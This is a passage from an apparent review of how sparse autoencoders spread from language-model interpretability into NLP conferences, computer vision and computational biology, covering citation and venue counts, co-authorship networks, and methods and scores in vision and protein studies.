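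NLP researchers already had a workshop for this kind of work, BlackboxNLP, which began in 2018. Its first proceedings include a paper by Trifonov and colleagues on sparse, interpretable sentence embeddings, an early method related to the SAE. At the seventh edition, in Miami in November 2024, Ghilardi and colleagues presented a way to train SAEs with less compute by transferring what an SAE has learned at one layer to another. Saphra and Wiegreffe published their paper on the divided field in that edition's proceedings. A month later, Nanda (2024) reviewed the method's first year in *Sparse Autoencoders*, an invited talk at a NeurIPS workshop that covered how well SAEs had worked and what their biggest problems were.

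At the main machine-learning conferences, ICLR accepted the paper by Cunningham and colleagues for 2024 and the OpenAI paper by Gao and colleagues for 2025. NeurIPS 2024 included a paper on gated SAEs, which determine separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. ICML 2025 included one on "Matryoshka" SAEs, which nest small sets of features inside larger ones. The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) followed in 2025. Deng and colleagues presented work on features specific to one human language at ACL that summer, and Shu and colleagues published their survey at EMNLP in November.

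By 2026, NLP researchers were also testing the method's basic promise, that SAE features separate concepts better than a model's own neurons do. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, published at the European ACL conference in Rabat in March. They compared each neuron's or feature's activity on different concepts using a score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and largest when they do not overlap. Across five datasets and two language models, Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1, the SAE features separated concepts better. The features also gave more precise control over a concept when the team partly suppressed them instead of switching them off.

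The reference list of *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, the October 2026 survey, gives a rough measure of how the venues changed. Of its 134 works, 77 are papers from the conferences below. The ACL row includes industry papers, one student paper and papers from Findings, a companion publication to the main conference proceedings.

| Conferences | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
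| ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, EACL | 0 | 20 | 25 |

Another 45 works are preprints, and only two are web articles, both by Anthropic. A few entries are not about SAEs, including two of the five conference papers from 2024, and the list has no 2026 papers from NeurIPS or EMNLP. The survey also drew on a search of the ACL Anthology, the archive of NLP papers. This favours the second row, but it also makes that row's zero for 2024 more convincing, because the search should have found any sizeable number of ACL papers from that year. SAEs seem to have reached the NLP conferences about a year after they reached ICLR.

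### What the 138 studies are about

The survey's authors, Salima Lamsiyah and three colleagues at the University of Luxembourg, assigned each of their 138 studies one main topic.

| Main topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature methodology | 0 | 4 | 13 | 16 | 33 |
| Dictionary design | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 | 28 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 |
| Safety and alignment | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 17 |
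| Knowledge and retrieval | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Speech and multimodal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Text analysis | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Linguistic structure | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| All | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 | 138 |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the bottom row, which appears to show rapid growth, is "not a publication-growth curve or first-appearance timeline". They dated each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint cited in its 2025 conference version counts towards 2025. This makes the method look younger than it is. For example, their reference list dates Cunningham and colleagues' paper to 2024 and Gao and colleagues' to 2025, although each was public the year before. The 138 studies are only those that fitted the survey's scope, and the 2026 figure covers only part of the year.

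Safety or alignment is the main topic of 17 studies (12%). Its share has changed little, from 11% in both 2024 and 2025 to 14% in 2026. The two largest topics are how to build the dictionary of features and how to describe and test what it contains. Both concern the method itself, and together they account for 44% of the studies.

The 12% counts only papers whose main topic is safety, which is a much stricter criterion than mentioning safety somewhere in the text, so it does not measure how many authors care about safety. *Towards Monosemanticity* is the only 2023 work in the reference list, so it is presumably the single 2023 study, which the survey classifies under dictionary design. If so, it is not among the 17 papers counted, even though Anthropic presented it as part of a long-term bet on AI safety.

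Much of the safety work tries to change what a model does. One line of research tries to make a model refuse harmful requests by turning up the features that are active when it refuses. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2024 that doing this constantly can damage unrelated abilities, and later teams added a gate that makes the change only when a request calls for it. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, has taken a similar course. Farrell and colleagues got mixed results from suppressing features permanently. Muhamed and colleagues then classified each input and intervened only on the relevant ones, while other teams used the features to decide how to alter the model's weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that such narrow safety results do not establish that a model is safe in general.

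Language-model researchers have also come to disagree about how useful SAEs are. Gurgurov and colleagues tried to make the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. A simple method that needs no SAE takes the average activation for text in that language, subtracts the average for other text, and adds the difference to the model's activations. It scored 84.5 on a measure that combines the right language with a relevant answer, while the same calculation on SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods worked at different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

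Results conflict on how useful SAE features are for classification. Gallifant and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE features did well against classifiers that used the model's activation at the last token. The advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues added a stronger baseline that combines activations from the whole passage. Heap and colleagues raised a more basic doubt by training SAEs on language models with random weights as well as on trained ones. In several settings, the features' automatic interpretability scores were similar for both. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

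Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that researchers who already know what they want to predict should begin with an ordinary classifier trained on labelled activations. They find SAEs more compelling for exploration, where researchers want a set of features to reuse across many questions. By this advice, an SAE is a better starting point for a hospital team exploring what its image model has learned than for one trying to detect a single known disease.

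### Safety papers at three machine-learning conferences

A tracker compiled in 2026 measures the growth of AI safety research among papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 and sort them into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and rated how central safety was to the paper.

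| Conference year | On AI safety | All accepted | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The total is 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of all accepted papers. Interpretability is the largest subdomain, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457 and adversarial robustness with 298. Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in 2023, the year the first SAE papers on language models appeared. The timing alone does not show that SAEs caused the change, since many other interpretability methods were growing too.

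The tracker cannot be used to count SAE papers, because its finest category, "interpretability", also covers circuits, probes and other techniques. It covers only papers that the classifier judged to be about safety. An SAE paper with no safety motive in its abstract, such as the ICLR 2025 paper by Demircan and colleagues on how language models learn from rewards, could easily be classed under explainability or capabilities instead. Searching the titles of the safety papers for "sparse autoencoder" would not recover such papers, and would also miss papers such as *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks and colleagues. The tracker also excludes the ACL conferences, which published 45 of the 77 conference papers in the survey's list. Most of the origin set is missing too, because only two of its six works appeared at the three conferences the tracker covers.

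### Who writes the papers

The tracker's compilers also searched the safety papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available text had a link to at least one of them. The share fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026.

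The compilers plot the years in between without giving figures, but by subtraction, about 445 of the linked papers date from 2020 to 2025. The three conferences accepted 1,320 safety papers in those years, so about a third had a link. The compilers describe the decline as slight, but the share fell by about half, from a third to 16%. They estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which is too few to explain the fall unless the misses were concentrated in 2026. The safety organisations still publish more each year, but most of the growth comes from researchers outside them.

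MATS, the training programme behind part of the work by Cunningham and colleagues, tops the tracker's list of lead organisations with 48 papers. The Canadian institute Mila has 46, though the compilers admit they credited it too generously, and Google DeepMind has 42. When papers are counted by any author's affiliation, the companies are ahead, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Much of the companies' presence at these conferences therefore comes from staff who co-author or supervise papers led by other organisations.

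A group of PhD students in the social sciences looked at these collaborations more closely. They collected 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, starting from landmark papers and checking their choices against four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and a textbook. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. When the students linked every pair of coauthors, more than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network.

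To reduce the influence of papers with many authors, they gave each link on a paper with n authors a weight of 1/√(n − 1). This only partly corrects the problem. *Towards Monosemanticity* has 25 authors, so each link would weigh about 0.2, and each author's 24 links would total 4.9, compared with 1 on a two-author paper. Weights of 1/(n − 1) would make both totals 1.

The students then measured betweenness, which is how often someone lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two other people. Fewer than 10% of the authors had several affiliations across their papers, but they made up more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. These figures are consistent only if most authors tie at zero, so that far fewer than a quarter score above the cut-off. If a full quarter did, 60% of them would be about 270 people, but 10% of all authors is only about 180. Ties at zero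 are likely to be that common, because someone with a single paper never connects two people who are not already co-authors.

Elite universities ranked as the most central institutions. The three institutions with the most papers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, ranked much lower, and the students describe them as insular. Four of the six origin works fit this description, as Anthropic and OpenAI staff wrote almost all of them.

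Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, questioned the result because he thought 200 papers were too few, given that MATS alone had contributed to about 185. He also pointed out that fellowship programmes borrow their mentors from other institutions. A paper written at such a programme may list only a mentor's or student's university, which would make universities look more central than they are. Kidd has an interest in seeing these programmes counted, but his objection is sound, and the students agreed to check. Another reader suggested adding citations. The students had considered this but, like Roytburg and Miller, preferred co-authorship because it is easier to interpret, so their network has the same limits as Roytburg and Miller's as evidence of where SAEs spread.

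### Two communities under one name

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability", two technical and two cultural. In the strictest technical sense, it is research that finds the causal steps inside a network between input and output. More loosely, it is any study of a network's internals. The term can also be used culturally, for either the work of people from one particular community or all interpretability research.

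The mechanistic interpretability community began with image models. Chris Olah introduced the term in 2020, while at OpenAI, to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a classification. The approach was new in computer vision. But when Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers had been doing similar work since at least 2016, and ACL had had an interpretability track since 2020. Many newcomers came through AI safety, where MATS was an important entry point, and had little contact with the earlier NLP work.

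Saphra and Wiegreffe sort researchers by how they entered the field, since the researchers' methods largely overlap. They write that NLP researchers began to call their own work "mechanistic" because charities connected with effective altruism gave millions to mechanistic research and students wanted to work on it. In 2024 the newer community was still submitting to general machine-learning conferences but mostly not to NLP ones, partly because of an ACL policy on preprints that has since changed.

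The survey lists no ACL papers for 2024 and 20 for 2025, which suggests that this barrier weakened soon afterwards. The newer community began submitting to ACL, NLP researchers took up SAEs themselves, or both. At least some NLP researchers did, including Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP who complained in 2023 that a safety paper ignored years of earlier work. He co-authored two SAE papers in the survey's list, at ICLR 2025 and ACL 2026.

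Among later papers, *Unboxing the Black Box* retells the clash between the two communities but describes both as united by the goal of AI safety. That is hard to reconcile with Saphra and Wiegreffe's history, in which safety arguments drew in the newcomers while NLP researchers had been analysing linguistic structure. *Unboxing the Black Box* also says that academics have not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic", which Saphra and Wiegreffe would dispute. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) acknowledges the word's narrow cultural meaning but deliberately uses the term more widely, to include earlier research in NLP and computer vision.

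In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey from November with Saphra among its authors, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace mechanistic interpretability back to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986 and say that previously scattered communities "increasingly converged under this term". They write that SAEs build directly on decades of sparse coding, citing Olshausen and Field among others, which gives the older tradition much of the credit its defenders wanted. They also colour-code representative citations to separate formally published work from work without peer review, so the informal literature of 2022 to 2024 is still important enough to need a label.

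A joint survey shows that some people from both sides now work together, but those who agree to write one are probably the least divided. Measuring the split would require something like Roytburg and Miller's homophily calculation, applied to interpretability researchers. Assigning people to a side would be difficult, because a publication record does not show whether someone entered the field through a linguistics seminar or a safety fellowship.

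### The baseline for other fields

Citation rates in computer vision or biology should ideally be compared with the rate among language-model papers that use the same method. If 70% of the SAE papers in a field cited the origin set, that would look low if the language-model rate were 95% and unremarkable if it were 65%. Nobody appears to have measured the language-model rate, and it cannot be calculated from the papers described above because the counting rule requires complete reference lists. Without this baseline, a rate in another field can be called high or low in itself, but not higher or lower than the rate in language-model research.

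The October 2026 survey at least indicates which works language-model interpretability researchers still cite, though it does not belong in a field sample because surveys cite far more widely than ordinary papers. It cites the four of the six origin works that applied SAEs to real language models at some length: Cunningham, Bricken, Templeton and Gao. It omits the two that laid the groundwork, *Toy Models of Superposition* and the Conjecture report, although Lamsiyah and colleagues define superposition in an appendix. A biology paper that cites only Cunningham and Bricken is therefore following much the same practice as language-model specialists.

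A paper can cite an origin work and still describe it inaccurately. Barez and colleagues cite Cunningham and Templeton together for extracting features from models with billions of parameters, but the larger of the two models that Cunningham and colleagues studied had 410 million. Even authors who know the field well make such mistakes, so a similar one in a medical paper would not show that its authors had learned of the work second-hand.

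Several of the six origin works give safety as a main reason for the research, but most of the 138 language-model studies have some other main topic. Other fields should therefore not be expected to mention safety as often as the origin works do. If few papers on proteins or X-rays mention AI safety, part of the reason may be that many of the language-model papers researchers in those fields learned from also had other main topics.

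## Computer vision and image generation

SAEs reached image models about seven months after the first papers on language models. Cunningham and colleagues posted their language-model paper in September 2023, and by April 2024 a participant in the MATS programme had written a web post about an SAE for a vision transformer. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) cites no earlier SAE on an image model.

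In June 2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied SAEs to a convolutional network, an older kind of image classifier and the kind on which mechanistic interpretability research started. The 2020 article *Curve Detectors* had described neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves and together cover every orientation. Gorton's SAEs found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in this set, and split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts.

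A month later, Sukrut Rao and three colleagues released *Discover-then-Name* (2024), which uses an SAE to build image classifiers that people can interpret. They trained the SAE on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from captioned images to give a picture and its description similar vectors. They then named its features automatically and trained a simple classifier on them for each new task.

Researchers next applied SAEs to image generators, in October 2024. Viacheslav Surkov and colleagues describe *One-Step is Enough* (2024) as the first study of SAEs for interpreting text-to-image diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. They trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, which needs only a few steps, and edited pictures during generation by turning features on and off. The same features worked in the slower SDXL base model without further training.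 Pach and colleagues cite three more SAE papers on diffusion models from the following three months.

Vision may have had a head start with SAEs because its researchers were already splitting the activations of trained networks into concepts. Thomas Fel and colleagues published one such method, CRAFT, at CVPR 2023, a few months before Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Another 2023 paper by Fel's group unified several of these methods as forms of dictionary learning, and *Sparse CLIP* (2026) credits it with doing so.

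Vision researchers started using SAEs early, but use did not become widespread. *Prisma* (2025), an open-source toolkit for studying image and video models, attributes slow progress in vision partly to a lack of tools. In October 2025, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues) still called SAEs "understudied in the visual domain".

### What changes when the input is an image

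A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and processes each one much as a language model processes a token. For example, DINOv3, a model that learns from images without labels, divides a 256-by-256-pixel image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. Its large version represents each patch as 1,024 numbers. Many vision transformers also have a class token, an extra vector that holds information about the whole image.

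The researcher has to choose which of these vectors to train the SAE on. If it learns from class tokens, a feature shows which pictures contain a concept but not where the concept appears. If it learns from patches, each feature also has a rough map of its location, and there is far more training data. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1.28 million training pictures, which provide one class token each but about 328 million patches in total.

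Patch maps can mislead because patches exchange information in every layer, so by the last layer a patch's vector may depend on something elsewhere in the picture. If a feature for indoor scenes were strongest on a blank piece of wall, someone who looked only at that patch would think the feature represented walls. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the usual practice of showing the most active images or patches works only for features with a definite location. Some features have no location. For example, the forum post *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* reports a CLIP feature for "there being two of something", which no single patch could show.

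A whole picture can activate a feature without further context, as Pach and colleagues point out, so a person can look at the 16 pictures that activate a feature most and quickly see whether they have something in common. Words are harder to judge in this respect because people usually need the surrounding text to tell what a feature is responding to.

A diffusion model runs the same network at every step, each time on a less noisy version of the picture, so a feature may act differently in early steps than in late ones. *TIDE* (2025) and *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) both adapt the SAE to this sequence of steps. Language models have no direct equivalent of the sequence, so vision researchers added this part of the method themselves.

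### Pach and colleagues: do features stand for one thing?

Pach and colleagues wanted to measure how closely a feature corresponds to a single concept. They trained SAEs on ImageNet activations from four image encoders, including CLIP. In most experiments, an average of 20 features could be active per activation vector, and the hidden layer was between one and 64 times as wide as the layer under study.

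Their MonoSemanticity score (MS) measures whether the pictures that activate a feature resemble each other:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums run over every pair of different pictures, n and m. The value aₙ is the feature's activity on picture n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of the two pictures as measured by a separate image model. Suppose two photographs of parrots have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to a photograph of a ruler. A feature with activity 1 on both parrots and 0.1 on the ruler scores 0.77. A feature that is equally active on all three photographs scores 0.37.

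In the CLIP layers tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best feature of an SAE no wider than the layer scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and type of SAE. Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring formula. An ordinary neuron is somewhat active on almost every picture, so nearly all pairs of pictures count, and its score ends up close to the similarity of two random photographs even if the pictures that activate it most share a theme. An SAE feature is zero on most pictures, so it avoids this penalty.

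Reporting only the best feature's score makes an SAE look better than it is. Pach and colleagues found that the best feature in the widest SAEs scored a perfect 1.00 in every layer tested. But when they ranked all the features by score, the curve improved only up to four times the original width, and at 64 times it was lower than for an SAE with no extra width.

A user study gives better support for the score. Pach and colleagues showed people on Mechanical Turk the images that most activated each of two neurons and asked which set was more focused on one thing. Seventy-one people took part, and each of the 1,000 questions received three answers. The majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time on average. Agreement was 56.6%, close to chance, when the two neurons' scores were within 0.1 of each other, and 100% when they differed by 0.8 or more.

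The team also used the features to control LLaVA, a chatbot that processes images with CLIP's vision encoder. They placed an SAE between the encoder and the language model and changed one feature at a time. When they turned up a feature for pencils and asked for a love poem, the poem gradually became one about pencils. They compared this steering with the averaging method that had beaten SAE features in Gurgurov and colleagues' language-switching test, using GPT-4.1-mini to judge the results.

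| Result | SAE feature | Averaging method |
|---|---|---|
| Added concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Reply still followed the request | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Unwanted concept disappeared | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated content survived | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The SAE was no better at adding or removing the concept, but it did much less damage to the rest of the answer. The test favoured the SAE because the concepts came from 100 of its own features, whereas a user may want to control something for which it has no feature. Control was also imprecise at times, since a feature specific to golden retrievers could make LLaVA write about dogs in general.

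### Stevens and colleagues: finding what experts already know

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) hoped that SAEs could aid scientific discovery by finding patterns that nobody had named. Most ways of examining a model require the researcher to name a concept in advance and then check whether the model represents it. Because a new pattern has no existing labels to check against, the team tested whether SAEs could rediscover things that people had already labelled.

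They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on 100 million DINOv3 patches from ImageNet, about an eightieth of the number of activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used. They then tested the features on ADE20K, a set of scenes with human-labelled objects. For each object class, they picked the one feature that best predicted it and counted the class as covered if that feature's average precision was at least 0.3 (1 would be perfect). For comparison, they did the same with two older techniques: k-means, which sorts patches into clusters, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most.

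| Method | Reconstruction error | Classes covered, of 151 |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.62 | 4 |
| PCA | 0.35 | 12 |
| Standard SAE | 0.46 | 63 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.70 | 68 |

PCA reconstructed the activations best but found few of the objects, while the Matryoshka SAE found the most despite having the largest error. Low reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to whether people will recognize the features. The comparison with PCA is a little uneven because PCA had far fewer directions, but k-means had as many clusters as the SAEs had features and did even worse. In the revised paper, a Matryoshka SAE with a TopK encoder covers 87 classes.

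The team then trained an SAE on 56,300 pictures of fish. By the same standard, it had features for seven of ten labelled body parts. It did better on parts that cover many patches than on rare ones, which is a drawback for discovery because biologists may be most interested in rare structures.

These tests chose features using labels, which a scientist looking for something new would not have. Stevens and colleagues tried a method that needs much less labelling on butterflies. Some subspecies of *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* look almost identical because they have evolved to mimic each other. The team took three such pairs and ranked features by selectivity, which depends on how often a feature is stronger in a random picture of one subspecies than in a random picture of the other. Selectivity is 0 if this happens half the time and 1 if it happens always or never.

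In all three butterfly pairs, the top feature matched a trait that experts already use to tell the butterflies apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing, as did at least three of the top five features. One feature's highest-ranked *melpomene* picture was a mislabelled *erato*. The evidence is promising but limited, because the expert who judged the features was a co-author and judged only the top five, so there is no match rate for lower-ranked features. Stevens and colleagues present the work as a test of the tool, not as a biological discovery.

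### Where the papers appear and who writes them

*Discover-then-Name* appeared in the main proceedings of ECCV 2024. The October 2026 survey of SAEs in NLP lists no 2024 papers from the ACL conferences, so SAEs may have reached the main vision conferences before the main NLP ones. Gorton presented at an ICML 2024 workshop, Olson and colleagues presented at an ICCV 2025 workshop, and Pach and colleagues published in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. A search limited to the three big computer vision conferences, CVPR, ICCV and ECCV, would therefore miss important vision papers.

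On its website in December 2025, Ohio State's department of evolution and ecology announced Stevens and colleagues' preprint as a publication by co-author Tanya Berger-Wolf, so biologists may well have encountered SAEs through a paper that an index would classify as computer vision.

A program that matches papers by title could count a renamed paper as two. Pach and colleagues cite Surkov's *One-Step is Enough* by its earlier title, *Unpacking SDXL Turbo*. They also list a paper by Stevens and others, now called *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), as *Sparse autoencoders for scientifically rigorous interpretation of vision models*.

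Many authors come from ordinary vision research. Pach and colleagues worked at universities and institutes in Munich, Tübingen and Copenhagen, with money from general science funders such as the European Research Council. Fel came from concept-extraction research and now works directly with SAEs. He shares first authorship of *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Harvard's Kempner Institute that frames the SAE as a form of sparse dictionary learning. He also co-authored *Universal sparse autoencoders*, which looks for concepts that several vision models share.

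People from safety programmes were also involved from the beginning. The forum post *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* is a first-hand account of moving between the two groups. Its author spent a summer at MATS working on SAEs for vision models, then joined Meta's video generation team as a visiting researcher. The author mentions differences in culture and research, and "several lively debates" with other MATS participants about the decision to go to Meta.

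The groups share an interest in controlling models. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Sonia Joseph and colleagues suppressed selected features to protect CLIP from typographic attacks, in which text in a picture causes the model to misidentify what the picture shows. Their defence outperformed earlier ones, and steering worked best in the middle layers. Typographic attacks are a security problem that vision researchers would recognize even without an interest in AI safety.

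Some vision researchers now avoid using a separate SAE. *Sparse CLIP* builds sparsity into CLIP's own training, which is close to the first solution Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022. The paper reports that the resulting features are readable and still perform well on ordinary tasks. It cites Cunningham and colleagues but does not belong in the field sample because it does not train an autoencoder on another model's activations.

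### The vision count

Only two papers enter the vision count, far fewer than the intended eight, and both are from 2025.

| Entry | Pach and colleagues | Stevens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Origin works cited | Elhage, Bricken, Templeton, Gao | Elhage, Cunningham, Bricken, Templeton, Gao |
| Intermediary papers | Yes, including *Discover-then-Name* | Yes, including *Discover-then-Name* |
| Older sparse coding | Yes, including Olshausen and Field | Yes, including Olshausen and Field |
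| Names AI safety | Yes | No |

Both papers cite the origin set directly, but with only two papers, the 95% Wilson interval for the share that do so is 34% to 100%, which rules out very little. The reference list for Stevens and colleagues comes from their revised version, which cites work from as late as September 2026.

Five other papers are known to cite the origin set:

- *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) cites the Conjecture report.
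- *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) cites Templeton and Gao.
- *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) cites Elhage, Cunningham, Bricken and Gao.
- *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* cites Bricken and Gao.
- *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) cites Cunningham.

The counting rule requires complete reference lists, so it excludes these five papers. Including them would narrow the interval to between 65% and 100%, but the added precision would be misleading because none of them could have lowered the rate. They do show that direct citation continued into 2026, after vision had its own SAE papers that could have been cited instead. Of all seven papers, only *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* is known to cite the Conjecture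 report. It evidently drew on the forums, since it also cites a LessWrong comment.

Neither of the two counted papers treats the older literature as a substitute for the safety research. Vision papers can even discuss more of the older literature than the origin set did. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features* discusses Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder and the word-embedding work of Subramanian's group, neither of which Cunningham and colleagues cited.

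Some vision papers also took methods from the safety labs' papers they cite, whereas Mosbach and colleagues found that background mentions were common in NLP. Stevens and colleagues took a step for rescaling the SAE's directions from Bricken and colleagues, and followed Gao and colleagues in testing how well a single feature predicts a class. Pach and colleagues used Gao's work to set their learning rate.

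Stevens and colleagues cite five of the six origin works without mentioning AI safety. A keyword search could easily misclassify their paper as mentioning it, because the abstract contains the word "alignment". They use the word to mean the match between an SAE feature and a labelled concept, such as a fish's dorsal fin.

### One paper with two abstracts

The paper by Pach and colleagues is marked "yes" for naming safety, but this depends on which version is counted. The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings describes interpretability and steerability as "essential for AI safety". The abstract on their laboratory's page does not mention safety and begins with the finding that SAEs improve interpretability and steerability in language models.

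The laboratory's page shows the older abstract, which matches the first version of the preprint, from 3 April 2025. The main text of that version refers to "safe usage" but does not present the work as AI safety research. A later revision added the safety clause. The Munich Center for Machine Learning, with which several of the authors were affiliated, shows the newer abstract, so the two official pages would lead to different entries for the same paper.

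Besides changing the motive, the new abstract introduces the user study and drops a claim that the features match the biological taxonomy of species. A revised preprint has an appendix on broader impact, which connects the work to alignment and suggests that steering could make models ignore dangerous concepts. NeurIPS asks authors to consider the societal impact of their work, so the venue may have prompted some of these changes. The authors may equally have cared about safety from the start and left it out of a short abstract.

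The central project did not change. Both abstracts describe SAEs that make CLIP easier to interpret and that steer a chatbot through its vision encoder. A stated motive is therefore weak evidence of why researchers began a project, though it does show how they presented the result to a particular audience. The citations changed less, and the revised preprint and the conference paper cite the same four origin works. The "yes" in the table applies to the conference paper, and the April version would probably have received a "no".

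## Computational biology

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reached biology in October 2024, when Viktoria Schuster posted a preprint on an SAE for a model of gene activity in single cells. This was about a year after the first language-model papers and six months after the first web post on a vision model. Papers on proteins, cell microscopy and genomes followed within four months.

Sparse autoencoders suited biology because biologists already trained models on proteins and DNA much as others train them on text. Biologists also keep large databases of what genes and proteins do, so they can check features against existing knowledge. But biological sequences lack the intuitive meaning that concepts in text or pictures often have, as Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*. So while a vision researcher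 can guess what a feature represents from 16 pictures, a biologist needs some other test.

### Proteins, genomes, cells and microscope images

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in the chain. Most SAE papers in this field study one such model, ESM-2. Elana Simon and James Zou, at Stanford, posted *InterPLM* in November 2024, and *Nature Methods* published it in 2025. Etowah Adams and colleagues, in Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia, posted a preprint in February 2025 and published it at ICML the same year. Onkar Gujral and colleagues, at MIT, published a paper in the general science journal *PNAS*, also in 2025. Two major journals therefore published work using the method within about a year of its first use on proteins.

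*PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) extended it to Boltz-2, which predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together. Boltz-2 keeps a vector for each amino acid and one for every pair, so a protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 pair vectors. Because giving each pair its own features would be unmanageable, *PairSAE* summarised each amino acid's role in its pairs and trained one set of features to rebuild both kinds of vector.

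Evo 2 is a genome model that reads DNA letter by letter. Its developers, led by the Arc Institute, released it in February 2025 with a preprint that included SAE features they found with the interpretability company Goodfire. Outsiders usually add this kind of analysis after a model's release.

Single-cell models such as Geneformer and scGPT learn from measurements of how active each gene is in each cell. Both treat a cell as a sentence whose words are genes. Geneformer receives the genes in order of relative activity, while scGPT receives each gene with its activity value. Claye and colleagues applied SAEs to scGPT in October 2025, and a larger study of both models followed in March 2026.

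In December 2024, Konstantin Donhauser and colleagues, some of them at the drug-discovery company Recursion, posted a preprint on dictionary learning for cell microscopy. They found features for cell types and genetic changes, and reported that their own algorithm gave more selective features than a TopK SAE. Their abstract uses the Golden Gate Bridge as its example of a known concept, alluding to the best-known feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

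### How to check a feature against biology

For proteins, the usual test compares a feature with UniProt, a database that marks binding sites, structural regions and other properties along each protein. Simon and Zou developed a version that Migliorini and colleagues also use. They rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1, choose a threshold above which it counts as active, and compare the active positions with the database. The score is F1, which combines precision (how many active positions are correct) with recall (how much of the concept the feature finds):

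F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The result depends heavily on how the researcher counts recall. Suppose UniProt marks four zinc fingers, a common structural unit, each 25 amino acids long. A feature is active on two amino acids in each of three zinc fingers and on two amino acids elsewhere. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%. If every amino acid counts, its recall is 6/100 and its F1 is 0.11. If activating on any part of a zinc finger counts as finding it, its recall is 3/4 and its F1 is 0.75. The lenient count is reasonable, since a feature may mark a whole region by activating at one characteristic point, but it makes matches much easier to find.

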